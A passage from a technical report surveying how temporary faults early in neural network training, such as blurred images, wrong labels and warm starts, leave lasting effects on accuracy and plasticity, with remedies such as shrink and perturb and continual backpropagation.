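2. When B can learn again, both pathways receive the same remaining error, s − a − b.
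3. With two or more layers, the growth rate also depends on the pathway's own contribution, because the gradient for each layer contains the weights of the others. The stronger pathway therefore grows faster.
4. Once a + b reaches s, the error is zero and both pathways stop changing. Nothing then pushes B to catch up.

Suppose that s = 10, both contributions start at 0.01, and B is blocked until a reaches 1. The rule then gives these final values:

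| Layers per pathway | Final contribution of A | Final contribution of B | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 4.50 | 45% |
| 2 | 9.90 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 4 | 9.99 | 0.01 | 0.1% |

Without the interruption, each pathway would contribute half. Depth alone turns a small head start into near-total dominance, without a falling learning rate or nonlinearity.

Simulations with four layers per pathway followed the same pattern. When pathway B was blocked for the first 150 epochs, pathway A learned all the features. A block of the same length starting at epoch 400 affected only the features that the network had not yet learned, and one starting at epoch 750 had almost no effect. This fits a conjecture in *The Order Is The Message* (2026) that each feature has a critical period while it forms, whenever that happens in training. If so, a late fault could still do lasting harm to a feature that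 the network learns late.

Late blocks were harmless partly because of how Kleinman and colleagues defined them. They froze the weights of B but still counted its output, so a network with no remaining error had nothing to compensate for. Real blur would change that output and create new errors.

In a further simulation where A could never learn one feature, B, although blocked at the start, later learned that feature and no other. B had kept its ability to learn and lacked only an error to learn from. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) therefore distinguishes this winner-take-all effect from a loss of trainability, in which the whole network becomes worse at learning.

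### When clean data leave the answer open

The two-pathway model always computes the correct output eventually, so it cannot explain a loss of accuracy. To explain such a loss, Kleinman and colleagues used a different task, filling in the missing numbers of a 100-by-100 table. The network saw 2,000 of the 10,000 entries. The complete table had *rank* 5, meaning it was the sum of five tables, each the product of one column and one row.

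The model was a product of up to three matrices, again without nonlinearity. When such a model starts from small weights, gradient descent tends to find a low-rank table that fits the visible entries, usually the right one. The researchers instead trained it first on a different table of rank 10, and then for 30,000 epochs on the table of rank 5. With two or three matrices, a long enough first phase raised the final error on the hidden entries. The first phase made no difference with a single matrix, which never learns anything about hidden entries anyway.

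The harm arises because the visible entries don't determine the rest of the table. The first phase leaves behind extra components, which the model can use to fit the 2,000 visible entries while getting the others wrong. Removing those components would then not lower the training loss. A table of rank 10 has 1,900 free values, almost as many as there are visible entries. The lasting harm disappeared with 3,000 or 4,000 visible entries. It also did not occur when the first table had rank 2 or 5, since training on it left no extra components.

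An image classifier is closer to the case with few entries. It can fit all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in many ways, some of which use little fine detail. Earlier training could plausibly determine which of these solutions the classifier reaches, although the table experiment cannot show that blur works the same way.

### The timing of regularization

Early training can also have lasting effects when the data are clean throughout. *Regularization* techniques, such as weight decay, help a network perform well on new examples. Golatkar and colleagues switched regularization on or off during 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 had a test error of about 5% with weight decay throughout, and stopping the decay after 100 epochs made no appreciable difference. Starting weight decay at epoch 50 gave an error of about 7%, even though the network then trained with it for 150 epochs.

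They also applied weight decay for only 50 epochs, starting at different points in training. Compared with no decay, this raised accuracy by 1.92 points when it started at epoch 0, 1.39 points at epoch 25 and 0.24 points at epoch 50. The weights kept moving after each change, so the network was not stuck. This is hysteresis as this report uses the term, because networks that finished training with the same loss function differed depending on their early training.

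The learning rate is again part of the explanation. An update of a given size changes the direction of smaller weights more, so weight decay raises the effective learning rate by shrinking the weights. The average effective learning rate over the first 100 epochs had a correlation of 0.96 with final accuracy, compared with 0.85 for the last 100. The timing effect also appeared when the learning rate fell in steps every 60 epochs, but a test with a constant rate was inconclusive.

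*Data augmentation*, another form of regularization, depends less on timing. It trains the network on randomly altered copies of the pictures, in this case shifted or mirrored ones. In ResNet-18, 50 epochs of it had a similar effect for most starting points in training.

Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, used the idea of a critical period to save computing time. They tracked how far the weights had turned from their starting direction and took the point where this movement slowed as the end of the critical period. The network trained on three altered copies of each picture per epoch until then, and on one or fewer afterwards. This cut training time by up to 59.67% with little loss of accuracy. Because the random alterations continued to the end, the result mainly shows that later epochs need fewer examples, and it does not test whether a network recovers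 from a fault in the early training data.

### Blur that fades gradually

Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) dispute that early blur is simply harmful. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with strong blur for 13 epochs, weaker blur for 27 and mostly sharp images for 160. With ResNet-18, the average error on corrupted test images fell from 25.03% to 18.78%, but the error on clean images rose from 5.24% to 6.92%.

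Early blur still reduced accuracy on clean images. The blur also never ended completely, because a fifth of the images in the last 160 epochs were blurred. Blurring 20% of the images throughout training gave nearly the same benefit, with 18.02% error on corrupted images compared with 17.58% for the gradual schedule in that set of runs. It also gave a slightly lower error on clean images, 6.18% compared with 6.63%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from including blurred images, with little added by showing them first.

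One of the control experiments by Raj and colleagues is closer to a transient bias. They trained a network on strongly blurred pictures for 20 epochs and then on only sharp ones for 180, and its error on sharp test images was 20.21%. This is surprisingly high, since Achille and colleagues found severe damage only after much longer blur. Raj and colleagues attribute the error to the network forgetting what it had learned from blurred pictures, but that would explain errors on blurred test images better than errors on sharp ones. The result needs to be replicated before it can count as evidence that short exposures do this much harm.

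Gradually improving image quality during training can even coincide with higher clean accuracy. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated the development of human sight by slowly increasing sharpness, contrast and colour. On a collection of 1.5 million photographs, the version chosen for accuracy reached 65.03%, compared with 62.99% for ordinary training. A version chosen for balance lost 4.3 points but relied much more on the shapes of objects than on their textures. Each figure comes from a single seed, so the two-point gain may be due to chance.

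When Lu and colleagues applied the same range of degradations in random order, the network made fewer decisions based on shape. Blur contributed little to the reliance on shape. On a scale where 1 means the network always follows shape over texture, ordinary training gave 0.34, gradually reducing blur alone gave 0.41, and gradually improving contrast alone gave 0.73.

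## Wrong labels early in training

Wrong labels early in training can also do lasting harm, but not in every experiment. When Achille and colleagues trained networks on permuted labels first, the networks soon reached normal accuracy once the labels were correct. Other researchers have found that early wrong labels can lower final test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2 to 29 points, even after hundreds of epochs with correct labels. Much of this conflict comes from differences in whether the wrong labels follow a rule and how the network trains once they are gone.

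### Renamed classes and random labels

A permutation renames the classes consistently, so every car might be labeled "ship" and every ship "frog". Because the output units all start with random weights, training on renamed classes is the same as ordinary training with those units in a different order. When the true labels return, the hidden layers are as good as they would be after an equal number of clean epochs. Reordering the last layer's weights would be enough to repair the network, so it has little to relearn from the clean data.

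Random labels destroy this structure. Two pictures of cars get unrelated labels, so the features cars share don't help predict the labels. The network can lower its loss only by memorising individual pictures.

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, tested a severe form of this fault. They made copies of each training picture, blacked out random pixels in each copy and gave each its own random label. They trained a network on these copies until it had memorised the labels or stopped improving, then trained it on the original pictures with their true labels. The learning rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.1 for 150 epochs, 0.01 for the next 100 and 0.001 for the last 100.

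The researchers varied the clean phase's data augmentation (random crops and mirror images), weight decay and *momentum*, which adds a running sum of past gradients to each update. The table gives ResNet-18's average test accuracy over five seeds.

| Added to plain gradient descent | Random starting weights | After training on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
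| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Training first on random labels lowered the network's accuracy by 29 points under plain gradient descent, but did not lower it when the clean phase included all three additions. Liu and colleagues conclude that any two are enough to make the starting point irrelevant. That is nearly right, but two of the pairs left gaps of 0.5 and 0.7 points, more than the variation between seeds would suggest. The same general pattern appeared with three other architectures and on three other datasets.

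These results complicate the comparison between random labels and renamed classes. Achille and colleagues used weight decay and augmentation, and with both in use, even random labels did little lasting harm in the ResNet-18 experiment. Renaming should still do less harm, because it preserves the useful features. But neither team compared the two kinds of label under the same training settings, so the size of the difference is unknown.

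### Why only training accuracy recovers

Average training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every row of the table, including the row with 56% test accuracy, so training accuracy does not reveal the damage. This also limits what the random relabelling tests common in plasticity research can show. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) uses these tests to measure whether a network can still fit new training labels.

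A model with two weights shows how this can happen. It outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, classifies by the sign of the output, and trains with a squared loss. The original training data is a single picture with two bright pixels, (1, 1), in class +1. During the exposure, the data also includes a copy with the second pixel blacked out, (1, 0). Suppose the random labels are +1 for the picture and −1 for the copy. Fitting both labels requires w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 2.

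The clean phase contains only the original picture with its true label, +1. The model's output for this picture is already −1 + 2 = 1, so the loss and its gradient are zero and the weights don't change. Training accuracy is 100%, but a test picture of the same class with a dark second pixel gets an output of −1. A model trained from zero weights on only the clean picture would end with both weights at 0.5 and classify both pictures correctly.

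Augmenting the training data with the darkened copy and its true label can repair the model by moving the weights to (1, 0). A little weight decay also works, because it favours the smallest weights that fit the picture, which brings both close to 0.5.

An image classifier can likewise fit its training images in many ways. Liu and colleagues measured how far the weights moved during plain training on clean data, relative to the norm of the final weights. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this distance was 0.95 from random starting weights but only 0.21 from weights first trained on random labels. In the second case, training stopped at a nearby solution that fitted the true labels.

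With all three additions, the distance after random labels was 12.4 times the final length of the weights. This is possible only if the weights shrank to less than a tenth of their earlier length. Part of the movement was therefore shrinkage, and the distance does not show that the weights turned in an entirely new direction.

The altered copies probably make this test harsher than ordinary mislabelling. In a linear model with a squared loss, random labels on only the original pictures would have no effect on the final weights after full clean training. Both phases would move the weights only in directions spanned by the training pictures, and the true labels determine the final weights along those directions. Training on altered copies also moves the weights in other directions, which clean training can't reverse. Consistent with this, final accuracy under plain training fell as the number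 of copies per picture rose, and it fell fastest at first. But deep networks are not linear, so unaltered pictures with wrong labels can still do lasting harm.

### Larger steps and fresh noise

Momentum would not help the two-weight model, because its gradient is zero. It may have helped ResNet-18 by making updates larger. With the usual setting of 0.9, a steady gradient produces updates ten times as large as without momentum, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. This would fit Pawlak's finding that a high learning rate after blur nearly closed the gap in accuracy.

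However, a high learning rate at the start of the clean phase is not always enough for recovery. The plain runs began their clean phase at 0.1, the same rate Pawlak used to restart, and still lost 29 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a much larger rate might have let these networks recover, but they used standard schedules to isolate the effect of regularization.

More label noise can also repair the damage. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) describes networks that started from a poor solution of the kind Liu and colleagues had found, with 100% training accuracy. Plain gradient descent would have stayed there, because both the gradient and its random variation vanish when the training loss is zero. Randomly flipping labels with a probability of 0.2 kept the weights moving, and test accuracy came within 1% of the usual level. Unlike fixed false labels,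 which reward memorisation, random flips during training prevent the network from settling on any one memorised answer.

### Features that are only partly useful

Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found lasting harm even with momentum and weight decay. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs with altered data, then for 1,500 epochs with the full, correct dataset. In two conditions, all the labels were wrong at first, and the researchers corrected a fixed number, about 50 of the 50,000, after each epoch. In a third, the labels were always correct, but the researchers began with a small part of the dataset and gradually added the rest.

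| Data in the first 1,000 epochs | Final training accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.83% | 85.2% |
| Wrong labels, redrawn every epoch | 99.81% | 83.2% |
| Wrong labels, fixed until corrected | 99.80% | 80.8% |
| Correct labels, growing dataset | 99.82% | 76.6% |

Redrawn labels did less harm than fixed ones, perhaps because a network cannot memorise them. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) confirms this for an ImageNet classifier, whose accuracy on random labels stayed near chance when the researchers reshuffled the labels every epoch. The largest loss came from the condition without false labels, so early overfitting to a small dataset can do more lasting harm than wrong labels.

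To find out why, Igl and colleagues trained for 700 epochs with a constant share of unaltered data, then for 800 on the full, correct dataset. After each phase, they froze the hidden layers and fitted a new last layer to the correct data. Test accuracy after the first phase measured how useful the early features were, and accuracy after the second measured how well the network had recovered.

The network recovered well when its early features were almost useless, allowing an accuracy of about 30%, but its final accuracy was markedly lower when they allowed about 60%. The researchers' explanation, the *legacy feature* hypothesis, is that a network tends to keep early features that are relevant to the new data, even if better ones are possible, but replaces useless ones. Achille and colleagues saw a similar contrast between blurred pictures and pure noise.

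The hypothesis predicts that a network with partly useful early features will need more of them to tell the classes apart. The researchers tested this by measuring how strongly the final features varied in different directions. As predicted, the weaker directions contributed more in these networks. Networks with nearly useless early features recovered well, which also suggests that a general loss of flexibility, such as hidden units that always output zero, is not the main cause.

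In a further test, a network with new random weights trained for 1,000 epochs on the damaged network's predictions for the training pictures. It reached the test accuracy of normal training. Those predictions were 99.8% correct, so the new network had nearly clean labels. The result still shows that the damage was in the old network's features and that starting from new weights avoided it.

The learning rate may have worsened the harm. Igl and colleagues kept it at 0.0003 throughout, following practice in reinforcement learning. Even their unexposed network reached only 85.2% accuracy, while ResNet-18 reached 95.3% in the best runs by Liu and colleagues. A higher rate after the exposure might have replaced more of the legacy features, but Igl and colleagues did not test one.

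### What networks learn from random labels

Training on random labels can also help later learning. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels. They then gave the network a new last layer and trained it on 25,000 other pictures. Before this second round of training, they rescaled each layer's weights to their original size to rule out a simple effect of larger weights.

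With five random classes and 120 epochs of exposure, the network later learned the true labels faster than a fresh one, but with 50 random classes, 80 epochs and larger starting weights, it learned more slowly. Neither network fully recovered, as final test accuracy on true labels was lower in both cases. The networks trained with momentum but without weight decay or augmentation, and the learning rate started at about 0.01. Adjusted for momentum, the step size was about the same as in the plain runs by Liu and colleagues, which also showed lasting harm.

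The benefit comes from what Maennel and colleagues call *alignment*. In patches of two neighbouring pixels, the pixels usually have similar brightness, so the patches vary a lot in overall brightness and little in the difference between the pixels. These two directions of variation are the *principal components* of the patches. Alignment means that the first-layer filters, taken together, come to have the same principal components as the patches.

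Maennel and colleagues prove this for inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution, using an argument from symmetry:

1. The starting weights favour no direction, and the random labels have nothing to do with the pictures.
2. Reversing the sign of one principal component therefore leaves the statistics of the whole training problem unchanged.
3. After training, a filter with weights a and b along the two components must be as likely as one with weights a and −b.
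4. The two weights are then uncorrelated across filters, so the filters vary along the same principal components as the patches.

The spread of the filters along each component changes during training. It tends to rise with the variation in the pictures and then fall for the strongest components. In a small network, the researchers drew new filters at random with the same covariance as the trained ones, and training sped up almost as much. The benefit therefore came from the overall statistics of the filters, not from memorised labels. The researchers also observed alignment with true labels, so it is not an advantage unique to random ones.

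They also produced much of the effect without any training on random labels. They computed filters for three layers directly from the pictures, and the network reached 40% test accuracy after 100 updates, compared with 31% when it started from ordinary random weights. After 1,000 updates the difference was 3 points, 56% compared with 53%.

The harm to learning speed probably comes from the later layers, which specialise in the random labels. When the task changes, many of their units stop responding to most pictures, leaving the network with less usable capacity. Wider layers reduced this problem. Igl and colleagues found that these inactive units were not the main reason for lower test accuracy in their networks, which suggests that slower learning and lower final accuracy can have different causes.

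Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, identify another way in which random labels can speed up learning. In a two-layer network, small starting weights in the second layer keep the gradients for the first layer small. A small dataset with random labels contains chance correlations that make the second layer grow quickly. When the true labels arrive, the first layer gets larger gradients and learns faster. The experiments used artificial tasks, such as finding the 6 of 20 entries whose product determines the label. Better starting weights or separate learning rates for the layers could give much of the same benefit, so the false labels are not essential.

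### Memorisation takes time

When only some labels are wrong, a network usually learns the true classes before it memorises the errors. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measured this in fully connected networks. After five epochs, the networks still predicted the true class for 95.7% of the mislabelled examples when 40% of labels were corrupted, and for 82.8% when 80% were corrupted. After 200 epochs, they had memorised 96 to 98% of the false labels. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6 and declined as memorisation increased.

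*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) reports the same order of learning on CIFAR-10. At several noise levels, training accuracy on the mislabelled pictures first fell, as one would expect if the network was learning their true classes, and later rose to 100%.

A short exposure to partly wrong labels may therefore do little harm, because the network has learned mostly true patterns by the time the labels are corrected. This is a prediction, since neither study corrected the labels and continued training. Maennel and colleagues varied the length of the random-label phase from 20 to 200 epochs but changed other settings at the same time. Liu and colleagues trained until the network had memorised the labels, and Igl and colleagues used fixed phase lengths. None of these experiments isolates the effect of exposure length.

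A network that memorises wrong labels still keeps some of what it learned first. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) describes networks whose middle layers kept useful class information after training on corrupted labels, even though the networks' predictions were poor. The retained information could speed up recovery. The drawback, if the legacy feature hypothesis is right, is that a network is least likely to replace features that are still fairly useful.

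Random labels also affect the alignment between neighbouring layers, which is different from the alignment between filters and pictures. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compared several architectures trained on true and random labels. With true labels, the inner weight matrices had low rank and neighbouring layers stayed aligned. With random labels, rank was much higher, and the alignment between layers appeared early but vanished with more training. If the same happens during a transient bias, the length of the exposure would determine how much of this alignment is left when the true labels return.

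### Similar accuracy from different features

Even a small share of wrong labels can change which features a network uses. Vashisht, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features*, trained networks with 10% of the labels corrupted until they fitted most of them, then restored the original labels. In one test, on the Waterbirds dataset, every training bird appeared on its matching background. Accuracy on test pictures with matching backgrounds was 78.1% after the noisy phase, compared with 85.2% for ordinary training. On mismatched backgrounds it was 44.1%, compared with 38.5%.

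The noisy phase made the networks somewhat less dependent on the background, although they still misclassified most birds on the wrong background. Vashisht and colleagues argue that memorising false labels leads the network to a more complicated solution, which it cannot leave once the labels are corrected. They present this as a benefit, because the network no longer relies only on the simplest feature. The 7-point loss on matching backgrounds shows that it can also reduce accuracy. Nearly all of the change would be invisible in an average over equal numbers of both kinds of picture, which falls only from 61.9% to 61.1%.

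## What earlier training leaves in the weights

Early training can lower a network's final accuracy even when nothing is wrong with the early data. The largest drop in accuracy that Igl and colleagues measured came from a correctly labelled dataset that started small and grew. Ash and Adams (2019) studied the simplest case in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. They split the training images into two random halves, trained a network on one half until it converged, and then trained it on both halves together. Starting from earlier weights like this is called a *warm start*. They compared the warm-started network with networks trained on the full set from random weights.

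The table gives average accuracy on validation images. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and SVHN consists of photographed house numbers.

| Model and optimizer | Dataset | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain gradient descent | CIFAR-10 | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | SVHN | 93.6% | 93.5% |
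| Logistic regression, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The warm-started networks fitted the training images as well as the fresh ones did, but they were less accurate on new images. Logistic regression lost little or no accuracy, as one would expect because its loss is convex. When Ash and Adams trained a network on half the data for only a few epochs before switching to the full set, its final accuracy was already lower.

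This complicates the study of transient bias, because people who correct a fault often collect more data at the same time. Suppose a hospital replaces a faulty X-ray machine and doubles its collection of images. A network that continues from its old weights could perform worse than a fresh one even if the fault had no lasting effect. A control network that trains first on clean versions of the early images would separate the effect of the fault from the effect of the earlier training.

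Most of these runs used a learning rate of 0.001, and none used data augmentation, which helps explain why even the fresh networks were far from the 95% that ResNet-18 can reach on CIFAR-10. Ash and Adams also tried learning rates up to 0.1 and several batch sizes. Some warm-started networks then matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights correlated little with their starting weights. Large updates seem to have repaired these networks by overwriting what they had learned. This agrees with Pawlak's finding that a high learning rate after blur nearly closed the gap in accuracy.

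### When a trained network learns worse than a fresh one

A warm start can lower accuracy on new images without making the training data harder to fit. *Loss of plasticity* often refers to a more basic failure. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, define it as a network's inability to optimise its objective as well as a randomly initialised one can. They add that the loss need not be permanent.

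*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) provides the most extensive demonstration. In one experiment, networks learned a sequence of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two classes of ImageNet photographs, such as cats and houses. They trained on each task for 250 epochs with 1,200 pictures. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they were at best slightly more accurate than a linear classifier.

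In another experiment, a ResNet-18 learned CIFAR-100 five classes at a time, with 200 epochs of training after each addition. The training included weight decay and data augmentation, and the learning rate returned to 0.1 each time classes were added. With few classes, continuing from the old weights worked better than starting again. After 40 classes it worked worse, and the gap grew until, with all 100 classes, the continued network was about 5% less accurate than a fresh one. Resetting the learning rate to a high value can therefore fail to prevent a drop in accuracy when the training data changes many times.

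A single temporary bias changes the training data only twice, when the fault appears and when it ends. Dohare and colleagues write that plasticity loss may not occur at all over a small number of tasks. Plasticity loss is more likely when faults keep recurring, as with a camera that slips out of place every month.

### Inactive and duplicate units

Many networks use *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the input is negative for every training image, the unit always outputs zero and the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero. The unit is then *dead* until changes in the data or in earlier layers make its input positive again. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a series of 800 tasks, each with the pixels of handwritten digits shuffled in a new way. By the end, up to 25% of the units were dead.

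*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) proves that ordinary gradient-based training cannot leave certain states with frozen or duplicate units. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights compute the same output and get the same gradient, so they remain identical. The proof applies to units that are exactly frozen or identical, and injected noise can move the network out of such a state.

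The share of dead units partly predicts final average accuracy. In *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), the correlation between the two was −0.51, which corresponds to about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy was 27 to 33% when fewer than about 8% of units were dead, and 20% or lower when more than 25% were.

Many units can die just after a network's training labels change. Lyle and colleagues trained a small network to memorise random labels for handwritten digits and then reshuffled the labels. At first, training mainly reduced the network's confidence in its old answers. The gradients were large and tended to push a unit's input in the same direction for every image, so many units died. Some became active again as the network began to fit the new labels.

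*Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) showed on a similar task that the Adam optimizer can make this worse. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. At the usual settings, each update moves the first average 10% of the way toward the new value and the second 0.1%. If a very small gradient suddenly becomes large and stays constant, the updates therefore grow to about 6.6 times their normal size after 12 steps. The researchers avoided the instability by making the second average adapt faster and increasing a small constant in the denominator.

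The end of a transient bias can make the loss jump, because predictions that fitted the biased data are suddenly wrong. Correcting the data gradually might do less harm. In their 2024 experiments, Lyle and colleagues replaced between 1% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels at a time, keeping the total number of replacements the same. Replacing 1% at a time barely impaired later learning, and larger steps did more harm. But experiments by Igl and colleagues showed that gradual correction doesn't guarantee good accuracy on new images.

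### Large weights and redundant features

Weights often grow during long training, which can slow learning in networks with normalization layers. These layers rescale their inputs, so multiplying the preceding weights by a constant doesn't change the output. But if those weights double in size, their gradient halves. Under plain gradient descent, each update is then half as large while the weights are twice as large, so their direction changes only a quarter as much. *SingularClip* (2026) lists this decline in the effective learning rate among the main mechanisms of plasticity loss.

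However, weight growth and plasticity loss don't always occur together. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) describes a network without nonlinearity whose weights kept growing while it continued to learn well. In a ReLU network, the weights stopped growing but plasticity still declined. Lyle and colleagues offer dead units as the reason, since these pass on no gradients and so also stop the growth of the weights that feed them.

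Another suspected cause is that a layer's units become redundant, which lowers the effective rank of its features. To measure this, Dohare and colleagues divide the strength of each direction of variation by the total, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and calculate

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

If one of four directions has 70% of the total strength and the other three have 10% each, the effective rank is only 2.6. In the shuffled-digit experiment, effective rank fell as plasticity declined. The researchers suggest that a network with few distinct features is a poor starting point for a new task, even if those features were enough for the old one.

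The evidence that low rank causes the problem is mixed. In the same experiment, a remedy that almost completely prevented plasticity loss left the networks with a lower effective rank than ordinary training did. In the August version of Zhang and colleagues' work, effective rank kept falling after self-relabelling ended, yet every network quickly regained its accuracy on automobiles.

Lyle and colleagues compared several of these measures across 128 networks that learned image classification through rewards. Weight size, weight rank, feature rank and the number of inactive units each correlated positively with plasticity in some tasks and negatively in others, so none of them is enough on its own to explain plasticity.

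### Curvature

In the push model, the shape of the loss can slow learning. If the learning rate multiplied by the curvature exceeds 2, each update overshoots the minimum and leaves the weight farther from it than before, so training diverges. The sharpest direction therefore limits the learning rate for all the others. Suppose a flat direction has a curvature of 0.01. If the sharpest direction has a curvature of 1, a learning rate of 1 is safe, and the distance to the minimum along the flat direction halves in about 69 updates. If the sharpest direction has a curvature of 100, a learning rate of 0.01 gives the same safety margin, and halving that distance takes about 6,900 updates.

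To test whether training itself makes the loss sharper, Lyle and colleagues compared gradient descent with a random walk that took steps of the same size. The largest curvatures grew in both cases, but much faster under gradient descent. Networks that had trained longer learned new targets more slowly, but their loss did not plateau at a higher level. In a recovery experiment, this would look like slow recovery that more training could complete.

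Very flat directions can also be a problem because the gradient along them is weak. *Directions of Curvature* proposes that networks lose plasticity as the number of directions with curvature declines. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) similarly reports that learning fails once the space of high-curvature directions collapses. A loss can have both problems at once, with a few very sharp directions and many nearly flat ones.

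The symptoms often occur together. *FIRE* (2026) derives bounds that connect curvature, inactive units and effective rank to how far each layer's weights are from preserving lengths and angles. But the symptoms don't always have the same cause, and Lyle and colleagues found that other mechanisms could still impair learning after one was treated.

### Shrinking the weights and adding noise

Retraining from random weights avoids these problems but discards everything the network has learned. Ash and Adams proposed a compromise called *shrink and perturb*. Before each new round of training, it changes every weight according to

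new weight = λ × old weight + noise

where λ is between 0 and 1 and the noise is small and random. With λ = 0.6, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of −0.004 give a new weight of 0.296.

In a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms or normalization, the shrinking step multiplies the outputs by λ^L. The top answer stays the same, but the network becomes less confident. With three layers and λ = 0.6, the outputs shrink to 0.216 of their former size. Suppose a two-class network scores the right answer 5 units above the wrong one on a familiar picture, and 5 units below it on a new picture. At the output, the gradients for these pictures are 0.007 and 0.993, so the new picture has about 150 times as much influence. After shrinking, the score differences are 1.08 units and the gradients are 0.25 and 0.75, so the new picture has only about 3 times as much influence.

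Ash and Adams think this better balance explains why the method works. They had found that new images produced much larger gradients than familiar ones in warm-started networks. When they added 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per round, networks with λ = 0.6 were as accurate as fresh ones and trained much faster. Shrinking the weights more made training take longer. Networks given noise without shrinking took much longer to train and were still less accurate than fresh ones. Shrinking only the last layer did not solve the problem either.

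The method keeps the network's existing answers, which is a drawback if those answers rely on a shortcut. After 100 time units of exposure in the cue model, the core feature contributes 1.24 to the margin and the cue 4.96. Shrinking with λ = 0.6 reduces these values to 0.74 and 2.98, so a reversed cue still produces the wrong answer. But the core feature now has a smaller gap to close and a larger gradient, so the clean training needed to outweigh the cue falls from 143 time units to about 20, or to about 4 with λ = 0.3. The method should speed up recovery from a shortcut without directly removing it, but Ash and Adams did not test this.

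### Replacing little-used units

Dohare and colleagues developed *continual backpropagation*, which replaces a few hidden units during ordinary training:

1. For each unit, keep a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. At a slow, fixed rate, choose the unit with the lowest average among those that have existed for a minimum number of updates.
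3. Give this unit new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so that it has no immediate effect on the output.
4. Protect it from replacement until it reaches the minimum age.

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the method replaced about one unit in the 512-unit last layer every 200 updates and eliminated the loss of plasticity. It requires extra bookkeeping and two additional settings.

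Other ways of resetting units have been less reliable. Lyle and colleagues found that resets sometimes slowed learning on individual tasks. In *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), networks trained with ReDO, a method that resets dormant units, ended with 62.3% of their units dormant, compared with 50.0% without it.

Continual backpropagation might help remove a learned shortcut that ordinary clean training leaves in place. A unit that responds only to the corner patch is inactive on clean images. Its running average then shrinks by 1% per update and falls below 1% of its old value after 459 updates, which makes the unit a candidate for replacement. But units in image classifiers rarely respond to only one thing, so this may remove only part of a shortcut.

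### Weight decay, normalization and starting again

Weight decay limits the growth of weights and takes almost no extra computation, but too much of it prevents a network from fitting the data. Ash and Adams found that weight decay did not close the gap after a warm start. On shuffled digits, it reduced plasticity loss, but units continued to die and effective rank continued to fall.

Lyle and colleagues had more success when they combined weight decay with *layer normalization*, which rescales the inputs to a layer's units for each image so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They trained three kinds of network on sequences of 20 CIFAR-10 tasks with new random labels, and some sequences also changed the images. Accuracy tended to improve from task to task. But Dohare and colleagues tested another form of normalization, which adjusts its statistics after each example, and found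 that it eventually made plasticity loss worse.

Retraining from scratch takes the most computation but leaves nothing of the earlier training in the weights. It removes the effect of a bias only if the new training data exclude the faulty examples. If researchers initialise the new network with features from an older model, the network keeps some effects of that model's training.

These remedies differ in whether anyone has tested them after a temporary fault.

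| Remedy | Evidence after a temporary fault | Evidence after new data or tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink and perturb | None in these studies | Ash and Adams; Dohare and colleagues |
| Resetting units | None in these studies | Dohare and colleagues; Lyle and colleagues |
| Weight decay | Liu and colleagues, after random labels | Ash and Adams; Dohare and colleagues; Lyle and colleagues |
| Starting again | Achille and colleagues, after blur | Ash and Adams; Dohare and colleagues |

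Lyle and colleagues came close to testing transient bias when they trained networks on random labels, but they replaced each set of random labels with another. Their experiments therefore measure how well a network can fit new labels, not whether it regains accuracy once the true labels return.

### Two histories with the same ending

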